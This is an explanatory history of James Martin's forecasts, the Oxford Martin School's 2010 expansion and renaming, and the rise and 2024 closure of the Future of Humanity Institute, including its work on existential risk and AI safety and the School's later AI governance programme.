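Martin edited his filmed interviews into a documentary with the same title as the book. He showed it to the actor Michael Douglas, then a neighbour in Bermuda, who offered to narrate it. The film lasts an hour and also covers artificial intelligence, genetics, robotics and nanotechnology (Danaylov, *James Martin's The Meaning Of The 21st Century*, 2010). Martin interviewed the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose institute the School was funding, about transhumanism, human extinction and future technologies (Future of Humanity Institute, *The Meaning of the 21st Century*, 2015). The film's American premiere was in Seattle in June 2007.

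*Nature* published a two-page review of the book, *Future perfect?*, in August 2006. The Publishers Weekly reviewer found the book exhilarating and thought-provoking, but also "just plain crazy in its zeal for emerging technologies", with its talk of people living to 1,000, and thought Martin should have split it into two or three books. The Kirkus Reviews reviewer wrote that his optimism sometimes verged on "Pollyanna territory".

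British reviews were warmer, though some of the praise came from people connected to Martin. In extracts that Penguin reprinted, Laurence Phelan of the Independent on Sunday called the book lively and readable, and Sir Crispin Tickell, one of Martin's interviewees, admired its "sheer scope" in the Times Literary Supplement. Three of the five endorsements in Penguin's *The Meaning Of The 21st Century* (2007) also come from people with ties to him: Rees and Lovelock, whom he had interviewed, and Susan Greenfield, who directed one of the School's institutes.

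The science writer John Gribbin wrote the most useful review, for The Independent. He called the book a "must read" but found Martin wrong in places where Gribbin knew the subject. He objected to a misleading account of hurricanes and to the claim that the Sun was "slightly hotter than usual". The sentence about the Sun is in extracts from the 2006 edition in the blog post *21st Century Thinking* (2016), but not in the later printing, so Martin may have accepted the criticism. Another error remained in the later printing, the claim that only 10 per cent of edible fish were left in the oceans. This was apparently a garbled version of a 2003 estimate by the biologists Ransom Myers and Boris Worm, which was about large predatory fish such as tuna and cod.

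Martin's answer to the charge of excessive faith in technology was that the technology to solve the problems already existed or was on its way, but the world lacked broad education and political will. Gribbin agreed that political will could prevent disaster, but thought the necessary political, social and religious reforms unlikely. Like Lovelock, he expected any thriving civilisation beyond the canyon to have at most a quarter of the present population.

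The answer deals with only part of the criticism, since a lack of political will has little to do with whether people can live to 1,000. Even where will is missing, a blueprint should explain how to create it, and Martin relied mainly on teaching the young and on disasters frightening governments into action. A reviewer of *The Meaning of the 21st Century* for a British bioethics website praised the book's breadth and optimism but found it sketchy on how anyone would carry out its recommendations. The same reviewer thought Martin careless about privacy because he suggested that governments might divide the public into security categories and barely discussed the risks.

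### Forecasts with dates

Martin's 2005 forecast that people would be working less within 20 years was wrong, at least for Britain. The average working week there was about 32 hours in both 2005 and 2025, according to the Office for National Statistics. Martin had told Garner that automation and competition from India and China would take jobs, and that people were already working too intensely to keep it up. But workers who lose jobs to machines usually look for other jobs, and harder work does not automatically lead to shorter hours.

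He did better on China, arguing in the later printing that it could make clean energy products more cheaply than anyone else and export them in vast numbers. China now makes most of the world's solar panels and electric cars. But Martin presented this as an opportunity rather than a prediction, and he expected fuel cells and hydrogen to matter much more than they have so far.

In 2010 Martin forecast that machines would do 80 per cent of jobs better than people within 30 years, and that a singularity would come. Both forecasts look far more plausible in late 2026 than they did then. AI systems can now write software and answer questions in ordinary language, which no machine did well in 2010. The 80 per cent figure is hard to judge because many jobs are physical, but the forecast runs until 2040.

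In his grimmest forecast, Martin told The Independent in 2011 that if the world carried on as usual, people would be using the word "giga-famine" by mid-century for a famine that killed more than a billion. No famine has come close to that scale, and war has caused most of the worst recent ones, but mid-century is still about 25 years away.

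## The 2010 renaming and the school's research on extinction and AI

### The matched funding of 2009–2010

In March 2009, during a worldwide banking crisis, Martin offered the School up to $50 million more, matching each dollar that other donors gave to new research projects within a year. He recalled in a School newsletter, *Introducing the new size and shape of the James Martin 21st Century* (2010), that people "thought I was nuts". He told Philanthropy Impact that he and the vice-chancellor believed some donors would give even in bad times if the cause was important enough.

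Newman reported that by late April 2010, 30 donors had pledged at least $1 million each, including the financiers George Soros and Adrian Beecroft. With Martin's half, the scheme raised $100 million for 19 projects, an average of about $5.3 million per project. The donors' $50 million averaged about $1.7 million per donor.

The School chose the 19 from more than 35 applications. Goldin wrote in the newsletter only that they had best met its criteria. *Ideas into Action* later listed four conditions for the School's support: research had to be of the highest academic quality, deal with a global problem, have an effect outside universities and be impossible without the School. The last condition fits poorly with matched funding, because a project that had already attracted a million dollars from someone else could probably have gone ahead in some form. Matched funding also gave donors a say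 in what the School studied, since a project that no donor would support could not get Martin's money.

The newsletter lists 29 programmes, 15 of them new. The other four winning projects, on infectious disease, stem cells, migration and population, went to the School's existing institutes.

| Theme | Existing programmes | New programmes | Total in 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy and environment | 3 | 7 | 10 |
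| Technology and society | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Health and medicine | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Ethics and governance | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| All | 14 | 15 | 29 |

The School doubled in size and moved towards natural science and engineering. The new programmes included ones on tidal power, solar cells, nuclear materials and crop plants. Another covered cosmology, on the grounds that astronomers' methods for handling huge amounts of data would help other sciences.

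It is less clear how the School spent the $100 million. Newman called it an endowment fund, but the School's funding for several of the new programmes ended in 2015, which suggests it spent much of the capital. Yet the School invested £50 million in its first ten years, less than the $100 million was worth in 2010. Some of the money may have paid for permanent posts, such as the new professorship in energy materials, or remained unspent in 2015.

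### A new name

The school was probably renamed between 7 September and 13 October 2010. The university still used the old name for a seminar recording dated 7 September. The vice-chancellor, Andrew Hamilton, referred to the "Oxford Martin School, as it is newly renamed" in his annual address, which the Oxford University Gazette printed on 13 October as *Oration by the Vice-Chancellor* (2010).

The University of Oxford's *Oxford Martin School* attributes the relaunch to the school's expansion. That explains the timing better than the new name, since a school with 29 programmes could have kept the old one. The university may have wanted a shorter name that began with Oxford, or one that sounded less like a secondary school, but these are guesses.

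Research programmes took the new name. By 2015 the Institute for Vaccine Design had become the Oxford Martin Programme on Vaccines, and the nanoscience institute had been renamed in the same way. The four themes were also new in 2010, though Goldin said they were not binding and many programmes worked across them. Goldin remained director, and most researchers still worked in their own departments. The School's address was already the Old Indian Institute, though it did not move into the renovated building until three years later.

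### How the Future of Humanity Institute began

Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), had been writing about existential risk since 2001. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* describes how Bostrom heard from Julian Savulescu, another Oxford philosopher, that Martin was planning to fund research on the future. Bostrom then made his case to the university's fundraising office. In FHI folklore, Bostrom also sat next to Martin at a donors' dinner, but the details are hazy.

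The School gave the Future of Humanity Institute its usual three-year grant, and the Faculty of Philosophy housed it. According to an early notice, the institute aimed to become "humanity's best effort at understanding its own long-term prospects". Its staff consisted of Bostrom and three paid researchers.

One of the three was Anders Sandberg, who later wrote the institute's final report. Sandberg (2024) writes in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that Martin took a special interest in FHI's research and argued for it whenever he visited Oxford. Within the School, FHI's job was to look for long-term dangers that the more specialised institutes would miss. Goldin pressed FHI and the other institutes to answer the "so what?" question of how their research could change anything.

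### What it studied

FHI's first large project, from 2006 to 2008, was an EU-funded study of the ethics of improving human abilities; extinction was not yet its main subject. Sandberg writes that lack of money pushed the staff towards work that funders and other academics would recognise. But in 2008 FHI also held a conference on global catastrophic risks, and Bostrom co-edited a book on them. The conference and the book helped to make the subject an academic field.

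Some of the research addressed questions that Martin had raised without answering, such as the danger from large scientific experiments. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg pointed out that when a calculated risk is very small, the chance that the calculation is wrong can matter more than the result. Suppose, for example, that physicists put the risk from a particle accelerator at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is one chance in a thousand that their argument contains a serious mistake, and that in that case the real risk is one in a thousand. The total risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the physicists' figure:

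0.999 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.001 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

Nearly all of this comes from the possible mistake. The three applied the idea to real accelerators and found earlier safety studies somewhat flawed, though this does not mean the accelerators were dangerous.

Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Michael Bonsall later estimated the most that natural hazards could plausibly contribute to the risk of extinction. If nature had a 1 per cent chance of ending humanity each century, the chance of surviving the roughly 3,000 centuries so far would be about one in 12 trillion:

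0.99³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 8 × 10⁻¹⁴

So the natural risk must be far below 1 per cent a century. But only a species that has survived can look back on its record, so any observer would find a long record, even if survival had been a matter of luck. FHI studied this problem for years, and the three researchers had to allow for it before they could trust the estimate.

AI became a main subject after 2009. Bostrom was writing a book on existential risk, and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. In May 2010 Newman reported that FHI was trying to make sure any "super-intelligent" machine would have a "friendly goal system", meaning aims that are safe for people. In 2011 and 2012 FHI hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey to work on technical AI safety. Bostrom's book appeared in 2014 as *Superintelligence* and became a bestseller.

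FHI started a team on AI governance in 2017, because safe methods would be of little use unless companies and governments adopted them. The team became FHI's largest and left the university in 2021 as the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. FHI also influenced the technology itself, partly through former staff. Jan Leike, for example, later helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. According to Ough, every major language model now depends on this method.

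### A small share of the School

FHI was one of the School's ten programmes in 2005 and one of 29, or about 3 per cent, in 2010. Four other 2010 programmes covered armed conflict, emerging infections, vaccines and geoengineering. Including them raises the share to 17 per cent, but they dealt mainly with disasters that would leave most of humanity alive.

FHI's share of the money was similar. Sandberg reports that the School gave it £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, and another £1.2 million between 2012 and 2014 through a programme on the impacts of future technology, which Bostrom also directed. The total is 5 per cent of the £50 million the School invested in its first decade. The Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute* dates the end of direct funding to 2012, presumably because the School counted the technology programme separately.

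That programme's best-known result was Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's estimate that up to 47 per cent of American jobs were at risk of automation within two decades. Sandberg calls the figure widely misunderstood. It describes jobs that machines might become able to do, though employers may still have reasons to keep people in them.

None of the 19 projects in the matched-funding scheme was about extinction or the dangers of AI. Even the new Institute for the Future of Computing planned to work on energy-efficient programs, sensor networks and security. This was most likely because few donors cared about extinction in 2009, and under Martin's rules a project without a donor got no matched funding.

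Martin also funded work on human survival outside Oxford. In 2007 he gave an endowment to a centre in Monterey that studies the spread of weapons. The centre became the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies and opened offices in Washington and Vienna, according to Middlebury College, which ran the graduate school where it was based. The gift was in keeping with his fear that a world war could end civilisation. In Oxford, from 2008 to 2013, the School supported an institute on ethics, law and armed conflict, which studied how law could restrain war.

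### Would FHI have existed without Martin?

Armstrong wrote in 2013 that without Martin "there would have been no FHI". Sandberg agrees that Martin's role "cannot be overstated", because academic funders prefer subjects with prestige and a track record, and FHI's had neither. Both men worked there and had reason to be grateful, but the accounts support them. Sandberg puts the School's share of FHI's funding from 2005 to 2016 at 60 per cent. The other 40 per cent came from private donors, who gave £760,000, and the insurer Amlin, which paid £900,000 for joint research on risk in the insurance business:

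£2.5 million ÷ (£2.5 million + £0.9 million + £0.76 million) ≈ 0.60

This share leaves out research grants such as the European Union's, so the true figure was somewhat lower. But Amlin's money began only in 2013, and the private donations averaged about £69,000 a year, barely enough to pay one researcher. The European grant was for human enhancement and would not have supported an institute on extinction.

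FHI's founding also depended on Savulescu telling Bostrom that Martin's money was available, and on Bostrom asking for it. Without the money, Bostrom would most likely have kept writing about existential risk as an ordinary philosopher, and other groups might have taken up the subject. The American Singularity Institute was already interested in the dangers of AI. Much richer donors also appeared later. Open Philanthropy, a Californian funder, gave FHI £13.3 million in 2018, more than five times the total it had received from the School. Such a donor could have founded a similar institute about ten years later, but by then FHI had spent a decade showing that such research was possible, and *Superintelligence* had persuaded many people that it was worth funding.

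### How it ended

FHI outlasted the School's funding by about ten years and had around 40 staff at its peak, shortly before the pandemic. Its final decline began in 2020, when the Faculty of Philosophy stopped it from hiring or raising money. Much of the £13.3 million remained unspent. By the staff's count, it once took 308 emails to get a small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had approved it. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

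In a statement printed by The Oxford Times, the university gave no specific reason for closing FHI. It said it regularly considered "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had made the decision after doing so. It recognised FHI's "important contribution" and expected researchers elsewhere in the university to continue the work.

Sandberg blames "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". Other former staff thought FHI shared the blame. Ough quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, its former administrator, as saying it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its training programme for young researchers, wrote in his 2021 resignation letter that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of relations with the university.

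In January 2023 a racist email that Bostrom had written in 1996 became public. He apologised, and the university suspended him while it investigated. It found his apology sincere and did not consider him a racist. According to Bostrom, the university later told him that the email played no part in the closure and that it simply lacked the capacity to manage FHI.

That explanation is plausible, because FHI had grown larger than the faculty responsible for it, and most of its staff were not philosophers. The School's original design contributed to the problem, because the School paid for institutes but left departments to run them. When the School's money stopped, FHI remained in a faculty with little interest in its work.

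### AI governance since 2023

Before FHI closed, the School had started another AI programme, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which it launched in September 2023 to help governments develop regulation (Oxford Martin School's *New programmes to focus on challenges of Net Zero, AI and critical*, 2023). Robert Trager, a specialist in international relations, leads it with Osborne. The Initiative says it aims to "anticipate and mitigate lasting risks from AI", which could include extinction but covers much else. In October 2026, for instance, its researchers argued that people with better AI agents could gain an advantage over everyone else. They cited an experiment in which agents bargained over real products, and buyers with weaker agents paid about 2 per cent more (Oxford Martin School's *AI agents could give everyone a lawyer, an accountant and a negotiator*).

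Outside money is again important. In March 2025, Open Philanthropy granted the initiative £4.25 million over four years, according to Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative* (2025). The School's own awards are usually about £1 million per programme. In 2024 it chose to fund one on detecting attacks on AI systems. For 2025–26 it also offered £1 million for research on the effects of generative AI, with OpenAI paying half and providing free use of its models, according to Oxford Faculty of Law's *Oxford Martin School funding call*. This gives the researchers access to models they might not otherwise have, but it also means a company is helping pay for a study of its own industry.

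The School's main funding competition has no set subject. In *Opportunities for research funding*, the Oxford Martin School asks for "high-risk high-reward" ideas that ordinary funders would refuse. The four winners it announced in October 2026 will study electrification, underground hydrogen, antifungal drugs and the ageing of the immune system. The School now groups its research under environment, health, society and economics, so existential risk is not a stated theme. It wasn't one in 2010 either, but the School then listed an institute that mainly studied it.
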